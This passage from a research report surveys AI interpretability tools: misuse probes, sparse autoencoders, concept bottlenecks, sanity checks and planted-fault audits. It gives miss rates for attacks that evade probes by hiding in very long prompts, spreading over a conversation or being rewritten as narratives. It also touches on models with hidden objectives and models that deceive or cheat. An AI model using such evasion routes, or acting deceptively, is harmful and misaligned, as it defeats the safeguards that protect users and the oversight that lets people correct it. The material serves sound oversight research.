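Each label used to train the probe covers a whole exchange, but a harmful answer may begin harmlessly. The team therefore gave more weight in training to the places where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token could not trigger a block. In tests on saved attacks, the probe did almost as well as the small classifier, though it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The two made fairly different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone.

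In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it and found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

Anthropic has since extended the approach to hacking. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company was deploying probes to flag possible cyber misuse in real time. Claude Fable 5's safeguards also screen activations first, and a classifier then makes the final decision, according to SC Media. When the safeguards detect cyber use, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 takes over. Anthropic considers the classifiers effective.

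DeepMind's results show more clearly where probes fail. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks and tested them on kinds of prompt that differed from the training data. Some prompts contained nearly a million tokens of harmless code with a harmful request added. The standard linear probe averages its score over all tokens, so the request had almost no effect on the result. If 100 tokens score 5 and 899,900 score −1, the average is still about −1. The probe the team selected averages scores over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average.

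| Classifier | Weighted error | Missed attacks in very long prompts | Missed attacks spread over a conversation | Missed attacks rewritten as narratives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 6.18% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe, which learns which tokens to weight | 3.53% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the classifier | 2.04% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

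The weighted error looks low beside the other columns because it counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This weighting is reasonable for a product in which attacks are very rare, but the selected probe missed more than two in five of the attacks rewritten as narratives. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model, and passing the uncertain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash brought the error below that of either method alone, though the uncertainty in these results was wide. The selected probe processes the activations with a small neural network before scoring them, so it no longer corresponds to a single direction.

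The findings informed the probes that DeepMind has put into Gemini. A misuse probe is a narrow model attached to a frontier model. It has one task, experts can label the right answers, and developers can measure its errors, much as the FDA would expect of Transpara. But it has no operational design domain, because users can send it anything. Even a good probe can fail badly on inputs its developers did not train it for, as happened with the million-token prompts.

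### Sparse autoencoders and concepts nobody named

Both TCAV and probes need someone to name a concept and collect examples. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to find a model's concepts without doing either. An SAE reads an activation x and computes a strength zᵢ for each of a large number of components, most of which should be zero. It then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

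Each dᵢ is a learned direction and b is a constant. In a common version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, the second penalises the use of many components, and λ sets the balance between them. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and b is zero. The SAE could rebuild it from the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) with strengths 3 and 4, a total of 7. If it has also learned the direction (0.6, 0.8), it can rebuild the activation from that one component with strength 5. Both versions are exact, but the second has a lower penalty. Researchers name a component afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most. They hope that the description with fewer components will also match the model's own concepts, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

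Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested that hope in 2025 on a practical task, recognising harmful intent in prompts to the open model Gemma 2. They expected a classifier built on a few SAE components to be unaffected by accidental patterns in the training data and therefore to do well on new kinds of prompt. They trained on about 4,000 examples and tested on 3,850 from other sources. The test set used different disguises for the harmful requests and different harmless prompts that looked harmful.

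A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier using one SAE component could not fit even the training data. With about 20 components, it did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, and training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues then trained an ordinary probe on the rebuilt activation x̂ instead of the original x. This probe also did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent. They could not tell whether the SAE had failed to learn a concept of harmful intent that was in the model, or whether the model had no single concept of it and the probe trained on x was combining many others.

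The SAE was more useful for finding faults in the data. The team used it to discover that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and removed these differences before the comparison. This may have helped the ordinary probe, which could otherwise have learned these accidental patterns. DeepMind made SAE research a lower priority after these results and similar ones elsewhere. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* examines whether SAEs even beat random baselines.

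### Checking a network part by part

Engineers can check an aeroplane part by part because they know what each part is for, but nobody assigns functions to the parts of a neural network. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) try to work out these functions after training so that an auditor can inspect a network in a similar way.

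For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most strongly and crops them to the parts that mattered, using a method based on relevance propagation. It then gives the crops to a second model such as CLIP, which assigns similar lists of numbers to images and texts with similar meanings. The average of these lists represents the neuron's role, so an auditor can type "ruler" and find the neurons whose averages are closest to the list for that word. Relevance scores also show how much each neuron contributed to a particular prediction.

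To audit a network, its developer lists valid concepts and spurious ones. A neuron's alignment with either list is its best match on that list, after subtracting its similarity to a blank prompt:

alignment = largest value of [similarity(concept, neuron) − similarity(blank, neuron)]

If a neuron has a similarity of 0.30 to "ruler" and 0.20 to a blank prompt, its alignment with "ruler" is 0.10. A person inspects the neurons that match neither list. This is the main advance over TCAV, which can test only the concepts that someone thinks of. In a network trained on everyday photographs, Dreyer and colleagues found that unmatched neurons contributing to the class "ox" responded to palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, all of which often appeared in the training photographs of oxen. Each of the 26 other classes they audited also relied partly on spurious or background features.

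Their medical example was a network that distinguishes melanoma, a skin cancer, from other skin conditions. Dermatologists use the ABCDE rule (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter, evolving), which Dreyer and colleagues turned into visible concepts, including "asymmetric lesion", "ragged border", "blue-white veil" and "large lesion". For "evolving" they used "crusty surface", a weak substitute, since a single photograph cannot show how a lesion has changed.

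The audit found neurons for several valid signs, including the blue-white veil. It also found neurons for rulers, blue plasters and reddened skin. The network relied heavily on plasters and red skin as evidence against melanoma, and slightly more on rulers as evidence for it. A plaster could therefore make the network less likely to detect a melanoma next to it.

Dreyer and colleagues tried two repairs. They removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the network's second-to-last layer, and separately retrained the network on images with artificial rulers, plasters and red skin added at random. Both repairs improved accuracy on clean images, with melanoma accuracy rising from 71.4% to 72.8%. But even with the neurons removed, adding a red tint reduced accuracy on the non-melanoma images by more than 20%. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to these features.

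The comparison with an aeroplane fails here. A mechanic who removes a faulty part knows that it no longer affects the aircraft, but the remaining neurons evidently carried some of the same information. SemanticLens had found only part of a real fault. Dreyer and colleagues discovered this by altering images and measuring the errors, much as Priyadershi and colleagues tested their driving model.

The method also relies on a second neural network to inspect the first. A paper label on an apple was enough to make CLIP misclassify it, so CLIP may also misinterpret the images that show what a neuron does. For melanoma, Dreyer and colleagues used a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions, which should help, but a certifier would then have to assess that model too.

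The harder problem for frontier oversight is that the SemanticLens experiments covered image models, and neurons in vision transformers had less clear roles than those in the older convolutional networks. This matters because large language models are also transformers. SemanticLens could in principle work on SAE components instead of neurons, but an auditor would then miss whatever the SAE left out.

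### Models that are readable by design

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She reasoned that an explanation made afterwards cannot match the model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the person relying on it may not know which. Rudin also disputed that readable models are usually less accurate. With well-organised data, such as a borrower's records, a short list of rules or points can often do about as well as a neural network.

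Two years earlier, Kim and colleagues had objected on practical grounds that switching to a readable model may be expensive for someone whose existing model already works well. Images pose a further difficulty, because even a short rule about individual pixels would be unreadable.

A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps the neural network but makes its last step readable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, summarise the design as

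x → c → y

The network first converts an input into scores for named concepts, then predicts the answer from those scores alone. Training rewards both correct concepts and correct answers. In the simplest version, the second step is a weighted sum. Suppose a skin model scores "ragged border" at 0.9 and "blue-white veil" at 0.7, with weights of 2 and 3, and reports melanoma when the total is above 3. The total is 1.8 + 2.1 = 3.9, so the model reports melanoma. A dermatologist who sees no veil can set that score to zero, which lowers the total to 1.8, and the model no longer reports melanoma.

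A heatmap would give the dermatologist no comparable way to correct the decision. However, the explanation covers only the step from concepts to answer, and the network may still infer a "ragged border" from the edge of a plaster. Someone also has to label the concepts in the training images. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a strict bottleneck often reduces accuracy, because it can discard useful information that the listed concepts do not cover.

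A common remedy is to add a second channel for information the named concepts miss. This restores accuracy but gives up the original guarantee that the answer depends only on named concepts.

### Language models with concepts built in

*Concept Layers* (2025) adds a layer to an existing language model, so a developer does not have to build a new model. The layer converts activations into scores for named concepts, which a person can read and change.

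Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, instead trained a new model with 8 billion weights, Steerling-8B. No existing list of concepts was large enough, so they extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts and used an automatic labeller to mark over a trillion tokens of text. The concept module sits just before the model's final step and works by addition, so the score for each possible output token is exactly the sum of contributions from the named concepts and from whatever they do not cover. A user can make a concept more or less influential by changing its contribution, without retraining the model.

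Building in concepts reduced capability modestly. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison mixes the effect of the concepts with the effect of less training. The company's scaling study is more informative because it compared models trained with and without the concept module over a thousandfold range of computing power. The module reduced performance slightly, the reduction did not grow with scale, and larger models made more of their predictions through concepts.

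This is good evidence against the idea that readability must involve larger tradeoffs as models grow, at least up to 8 billion weights. But the exact sum describes only the end of the computation. The underlying transformer still computes which concepts are active, and that part is as opaque as in any other transformer.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make a model's whole computation readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron has few connections as a result, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept across many neurons.

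The team wrote 20 simple tasks and, for each, removed as many parts of the model as possible while keeping performance at a set level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. In one task, the model had to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit had 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detected an opening quotation mark, another recorded whether it was single or double, and an attention step copied that information to the end. The model could do the task with only these parts, and did badly when the team removed only them.

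Another circuit determined whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It estimated how deeply the list was nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. The prediction held, and long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. Kästner and Crook want explanations to yield this kind of prediction about untried situations, and none of the concept methods above produced one so specific. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and finds that many of the nonzero weights can be understood individually, far more than in ordinary models.

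Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to reach frontier capability. Even with small models and simple tasks, a researcher needed about a day to understand each circuit.

They suggest training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations, and focusing on a narrow but important subject such as deception. In early experiments, changing the sparse model's record of the quotation mark also changed the ordinary model's choice. If this worked at scale, a frontier developer could have a readable model of one behaviour without making the whole product readable.

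### Why a guideline suits a concept list

The ABCDE rule is close to ideal for a concept bottleneck. It is short, dermatologists agreed on it before anyone trained the network, and they can label its signs in photographs. The task is also fixed, so the developer can measure how much accuracy the network loses when it is limited to the list. If the network does better with information outside the list, the developer has reason to investigate. The extra information might be a real sign of cancer that the guideline lacks, or an irrelevant feature of the photograph, such as a ruler.

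An open-ended assistant has no such guideline. It may have to debug a program, translate a poem and plan a journey in the same conversation. A list of concepts for one of these tasks would leave out most of what the others need. Steerling-8B's 33,000 concepts are an impressive attempt at a general list, but the model still needs a channel for whatever the list leaves out. That channel weakens the list as a safety measure, because a model could do its most worrying reasoning there.

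The concepts that matter for oversight are also hard to label in ordinary text. The label "deception" can apply to a passage about a fraud or a spy, and a model translating that passage should represent the concept without deceiving anyone. An overseer wants to know whether the model is deceiving its user, and documents about deception contain few examples of a model doing so.

A frontier developer can still use a short list of concepts if it doesn't require every answer to pass through the list. Anthropic's and DeepMind's misuse probes work this way. Each checks for one kind of request and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The developer can't claim to have explained the model's answers, but the model keeps its full capability.

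## Testing explanations against random networks

TCAV guards against meaningless concepts by comparing them with random pictures. In 2018 a team that included Been Kim, who led the work on TCAV, tested heatmaps by randomising the network's weights instead. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a heatmap that looks the same on it as on the trained network cannot be showing what the trained network learned.

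### Heatmaps that barely changed

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) started with a trained image classifier and a photograph of a bird. They replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers one block of layers at a time, starting nearest the output, and recomputed the saliency maps after each step. After 17 steps, no learned weights remained. They repeated the procedure on smaller networks that classified digits and clothing.

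The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed as the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. This method computes a gradient but discards negative values during the backward pass, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed.

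In a second test, the team shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same heatmaps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the heatmaps could not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses. Guided backpropagation's heatmaps did change, but they still highlighted most of the digit, so a viewer could easily have accepted them.

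For gradient times input and a related method, integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the team considered the sign of each score or only its strength. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 9 and 9. If the trained network's gradients are 1, −2, 2 and −1, the scores are 0, 0, 18 and −9. If the random network's gradients are −1, 1, −1 and 2, the scores are 0, 0, −9 and 18. The scores of both bright pixels have changed sign, but a map that shows only strength highlights the same two pixels both times. In the experiment, the bird remained visible after the team had randomized several blocks, although the correlation between the signed scores had dropped to about zero almost immediately. The same caution applies to LRP wherever it matches gradient times input.

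Adebayo and colleagues also compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no trained network, yet its output looked very similar to some of the heatmaps. To see why, they analysed a network with a single layer that slides a small filter across the image. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are switched on. In an even patch of sky, the same units are on everywhere, so every pixel has the same gradient. At the edge of a wing, the pattern of active units changes, and so does the gradient. This happens even when the filter weights are random. Since people expect a bird classifier to rely on the bird, they are likely to mistake a heatmap that outlines the bird for an explanation of the network's decision.

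### Why the test can mislead

A method can also fail this test because of the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a typical digit image contains only a digit. A random network may also respond mainly to the digit, in which case a faithful heatmap would highlight it for both the trained and the random network.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the correct heatmaps for trained and untrained networks should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object that belonged to the first of two groups. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for an untrained one. It had failed the test before but passed on this task, as did the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld agree that an explanation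 must depend on the model, but they doubt that the test is strict enough to help anyone choose between methods.

Their examples show that guided backpropagation maps depend on what the network has learned in at least some settings. But when each image contains one centred object, the map may look the same whether or not the network has learned anything, so the examples offer limited reassurance to an engineer working with such images.

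Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. Several of them had helped invent LRP, which scores poorly in such rankings, but their main argument is mathematical and easy to check. A common measure of similarity between maps A and B includes a term that is roughly

2 × covariance(A, B) / (variance(A) + variance(B))

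Two clear maps with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.6 score 0.6. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so they score about zero, which is the best possible result. Adding noise to a method's explanations can therefore improve its ranking.

Randomising the upper layers also leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the grass in a photograph, the upper layers cannot respond to it either, so a faithful heatmap should leave the grass blank both before and after randomisation. Many networks have skip connections, which carry information around a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes remained strongly related to the original ones, so a faithful heatmap should change little.

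To compare the ranking with another kind of evidence, Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each map scored highest and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the plain gradient, the reverse of their order in the random-network test. Blurring has its own drawback, since it produces images unlike those the network was trained on. They recommend using the random-network test only as a pass-or-fail check. A clear failure is a reason for suspicion, provided that the randomisation changed what the network does, but a pass proves little because noise also passes.

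### The same test on language models

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar problem. An SAE may produce tens of thousands of components, too many for people to inspect, so researchers often have a language model describe each component, then score the description by how well it predicts when the component is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether these scores would fall if the underlying model had learned nothing.

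They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each size, they compared the trained model with three random versions. One had new random weights throughout, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Another kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input, and randomised the rest. The third was the model before training. As a control, they ran the trained model on noise, replacing each token's embedding with new random numbers every time the token appeared.

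Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions, then used each one to judge whether the marked tokens in a text were the right ones. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as model size increased. A 2023 study had found a clear difference in a one-layer transformer, a result that would have been a poor guide to larger models.

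Heap and colleagues did find a difference in the components themselves when they used entropy to measure how widely each component's activity was spread over different tokens. A component that responds only to "bank" has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained model, entropy rose in later layers, as it should if those layers represent more abstract ideas. In the random versions, it was usually lower and did not rise like this, because many components responded to only one or a few tokens. But entropy is only a rough guide to abstraction, since the meaningless control also had high entropy.

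The random models probably scored well because a random network still passes on information about which word it received. A component that responds to "bank" is easy to describe, and that description may be a correct account of the little that the random network does. Yona and Greenfeld's objection therefore applies here too. Similar results on trained and random networks need not mean that the method is unfaithful. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score does not show that SAEs have found anything the model learned, not that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

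The result may also be partly specific to text. Other researchers had found that SAEs recover much more from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that a rare word often corresponds to a rare idea, while a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, does not have to be rare.

### Recovering known components

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment on artificial activations whose true components the researchers knew. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four designs of SAE, setting each to the correct total number of components and the correct number active at a time.

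They measured how well the SAEs rebuilt the activations with the usual score:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

When all 3,200 directions were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, for example, found only 3. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of the directions.

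In a more realistic version, the most common direction appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the directions and TopK recovered 43%, almost all of them common ones. An SAE can leave out a rare direction and still score almost as well. This bias is unfortunate for frontier oversight because a model may only rarely represent an intention to deceive its user.

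The artificial directions occurred independently of one another, unlike concepts in real text. In a separate test with more realistic correlations, TopK again did best. The experiment shows that an SAE can rebuild its input well without finding the right components, but the 7–9% figure is not an estimate of how many concepts SAEs find in real models.

### SAEs with random parts

Nobody has a list of the true components of real activations, so the team kept the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, they fixed the components' directions at random values. In another, they did the same with the weights that determine which inputs activate each component. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the directions started at random and could change only as long as their cosine similarity with the starting direction stayed at or above 0.8 (1 means the same direction and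 0 means perpendicular).

The team trained these SAEs on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and ran standard tests on them. The interpretability test measured how well a language model could use a description of each component to predict which of 100 texts would activate it. The best restricted SAE scored 0.87 and the fully trained one 0.90. The probing test measured how accurately a single component could predict a label such as a text's sentiment. The best restricted SAE scored 0.69 and the fully trained one 0.72. Guessing would score 0.5 on both tests.

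In the last test, causal editing, the researchers transferred component values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checked whether the model's output now placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as the language spoken in Paris. A restricted SAE scored 0.73 and the trained SAE 0.72.

These headline figures come from different restricted SAEs. The full results for BatchTopK on one layer of Gemma are more mixed:

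| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one component | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random activation weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The results show that an SAE's components can be easy to describe, predict labels or allow clean edits even if the SAE hasn't found the model's own concepts. One reason is that among 73,728 components, a few will match almost any label by chance.

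These results do not show that fully trained SAEs learn nothing, because no restricted SAE matched the trained one on every test. Across models, layers and designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better at explaining variance in all 30 comparisons, at probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20.

The soft-frozen SAE, which did best at editing, is also only partly random. Gemma's activations have more than 2,000 dimensions, so a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given concept. But each component can turn towards the concept until its similarity with its starting point falls to 0.8. Its similarity with the concept is then 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and that could be enough to make useful edits. When the team raised the minimum similarity with the starting point to 0.95, which restricts similarity with the concept to about 0.31, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. The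 freedom to turn therefore seems to explain some of the score but not most of it.

The team found that restricted versions of TopK came close to the trained version on real activations, and suggested that TopK's success with artificial data did not carry over. But if the standard tests cannot detect whether an SAE has found the right components, the trained version may have found more of them without scoring higher.

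### An explanation as an estimate

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. It had tested so many small regions, without correcting for this, that some appeared significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers make similar mistakes. It recommends that they treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state what they are estimating and how uncertain the estimate is, and test it against a specific alternative.

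The simplest alternative is that a random network would have produced an equally good explanation. A researcher applies the same method to a number of random networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If none of 20 random networks scores as well as the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If three do, p is 4/21, or about 0.19, and the explanation could easily be an artefact.

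The paper applies this test to probes on BERT, using 100 random versions of the model. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did far better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random versions at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain information about grammar, since much of it is already in the words and even random layers preserve it.

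The network used for comparison has to suit the claim. In one study, researchers trained a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. For comparison, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the final trained layers did clearly better than the random ones. This comparison separated what the layers had added from what was already in the embeddings. To isolate the effect of the last stage of training, a researcher could compare against a partly trained model instead.

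A misuse probe may not need to pass such a test, because a probe that catches requests for help with a cyberattack is useful even if a random network would have preserved the same telltale words. But a developer who claims that a model *knows* it is cheating is making a claim about what the model has learned, and should show that the signal reflects more than the words in the text.

Even when a result is significant, several explanations may fit equally well. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly, and so does one containing only B. A random network would match neither circuit, so both would pass the test. A researcher has to intervene to discover that the network uses both parts. When the input is 0, setting A to 1 changes the output to 1, which the circuit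 containing only B cannot predict. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal such backup parts.

According to the paper, these checks don't take too much compute, because many need no retraining and 20 random networks are enough to reach the usual 5% threshold. This is true of probes, but an SAE has to be retrained for each random network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, training each SAE took about 12 hours on a single high-end chip, so 20 would take about 240 hours even for models of modest size.

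### How far the norm has spread

Language researchers were comparing probes with random representations by 2018, the year of Adebayo and colleagues' paper, so they did not need heatmap researchers to introduce the idea. Researchers also made the comparison early for SAEs, using a one-layer model in 2023. But nobody kept making it as the models grew. Developers scaled SAEs up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 in 2024, before Heap and colleagues showed that the reassuring one-layer result did not hold for larger models.

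The test now looks routine among heatmap researchers. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, devotes a section to it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends it to networks that locate objects, and *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) uses it as one check on a new method. But researchers do not always heed the critics. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its heatmaps changed when the network was random and takes this as a sign that they show what the model really sees, even though noise would have passed the same test.

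Testing against random networks is less established for language-model tools. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites the work on SAEs with random parts, and *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) uses random comparisons when testing changes to a model's attention. These papers suggest that researchers are interested, but they do not show that frontier developers run such a test before relying on a tool. EASA's explanation objectives do not require one.

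## Testing explanations on faults planted in advance

An explanation method can pass the random-network test and still miss a serious fault. To test whether it would reveal one, researchers need a model with a known fault, and the surest way to get one is to plant the fault themselves. Heatmaps already had a reputation for exposing unplanted faults before researchers ran these tests.

### The horse and the photographer's tag

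Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language because he could read his questioners' faces, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts. He could not answer when he could not see a face. Machine-learning researchers use his name for models that get right answers from an unintended cue, or shortcut.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers, a neural network and an older type of model, on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well. Heatmaps made with LRP highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but for the older classifier they highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming the photograph's source. To check whether the older classifier relied on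 the tag, the team edited pictures. Removing the tag lowered its horse score, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

Medical models take similar shortcuts. Badgeley and colleagues found in 2019 that a network for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner, and DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reported in 2020 that AI for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays used shortcuts instead of signs of disease. If a hospital uses a portable scanner for patients too ill to move, a mark left by that scanner predicts illness. A network that learns the mark will do well on test images from the same hospital but may fail elsewhere.

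Lapuschkin and colleagues found the tag without being told about it, so heatmaps can reveal an unknown fault. But the tag was visible in the pictures, and anyone can see that a line of text is not part of a horse. The same team looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes and missed a less obvious shortcut. Their neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that made each picture square, which was usually plain blue next to a sky. They noticed this only after a program grouped similar heatmaps, and changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. A person still had to recognise that padding is not part of an aeroplane, and a radiologist might not recognise that a faint texture came from the scanner.

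### Planted shortcuts in X-ray classifiers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanations in cases where the examiner does not know what to look for. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs after altering the training images of one class. For example, they pasted a hospital tag reading "MGH" onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. In other versions, they added stripes or blurred the background.

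To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images that the network had put in other classes:

spurious score = (images that switch to the altered class) / (images tested)

They called a network faulty if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class. They then tried four heatmap methods, TCAV (which tests concepts the examiner names), and influence functions, which rank the training images by how much each affected a prediction.

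For heatmaps, they measured how similar two maps looked. By their rule of thumb, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Maps compared | Desired score | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag | High | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
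| Faulty and normal networks on untagged images | Low | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Faulty and normal networks on tagged images | Low | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag | Low | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also partly highlighted it when the network did not. Guided backpropagation was best at finding the tag and also gave the most false alarms, which fits its failure in the random-network test.

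The comparison on untagged images represents an examiner who does not know about the tag and never sees an image with one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods would not alert this examiner. The gradient's score of 0.37 is weak evidence for that, because the two networks' maps did differ. However, an examiner usually has only one network and so cannot compare maps, and no map can highlight a tag that is missing from the image. This test is also harder than the horse case, where anyone who looked through enough pictures would have seen the tag.

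The results depended on how visible the signal was. When the examiner knew about the tag or the stripes, both heatmaps and TCAV could detect them. Heatmaps did not reliably reveal the blur, and TCAV missed it even when the team tested for it. When the team tested only ordinary clinical concepts, TCAV could not distinguish a faulty network from a normal one, although it gave fewer false alarms than heatmaps. Influence functions ranked more of the altered training images near the top for all three signals, but only if the examiner started from an image containing the signal. Even then, the examiner could be wrongly reassured by the ranking, because the altered images all came from the predicted class.

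The team also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a model before. The team warned some of them about possible shortcuts. The median answers were:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
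| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or TCAV scores were less enthusiastic about the faulty model but did not reject it. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected it. Experts might do better when the model relies on a visible mark, since a radiologist knows that a hospital's tag has nothing to do with bone age, but expertise would probably help less with a slight blur.

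### A hidden objective in a version of Claude

Researchers who study language models plant faults too, and call the resulting models "model organisms". In an auditing game, they give such a model to investigators who do not know what is wrong with it. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* describes a version for image classifiers. One team trains a clean network and a similar one with a hidden harmful behaviour, and another team has to identify which is which.

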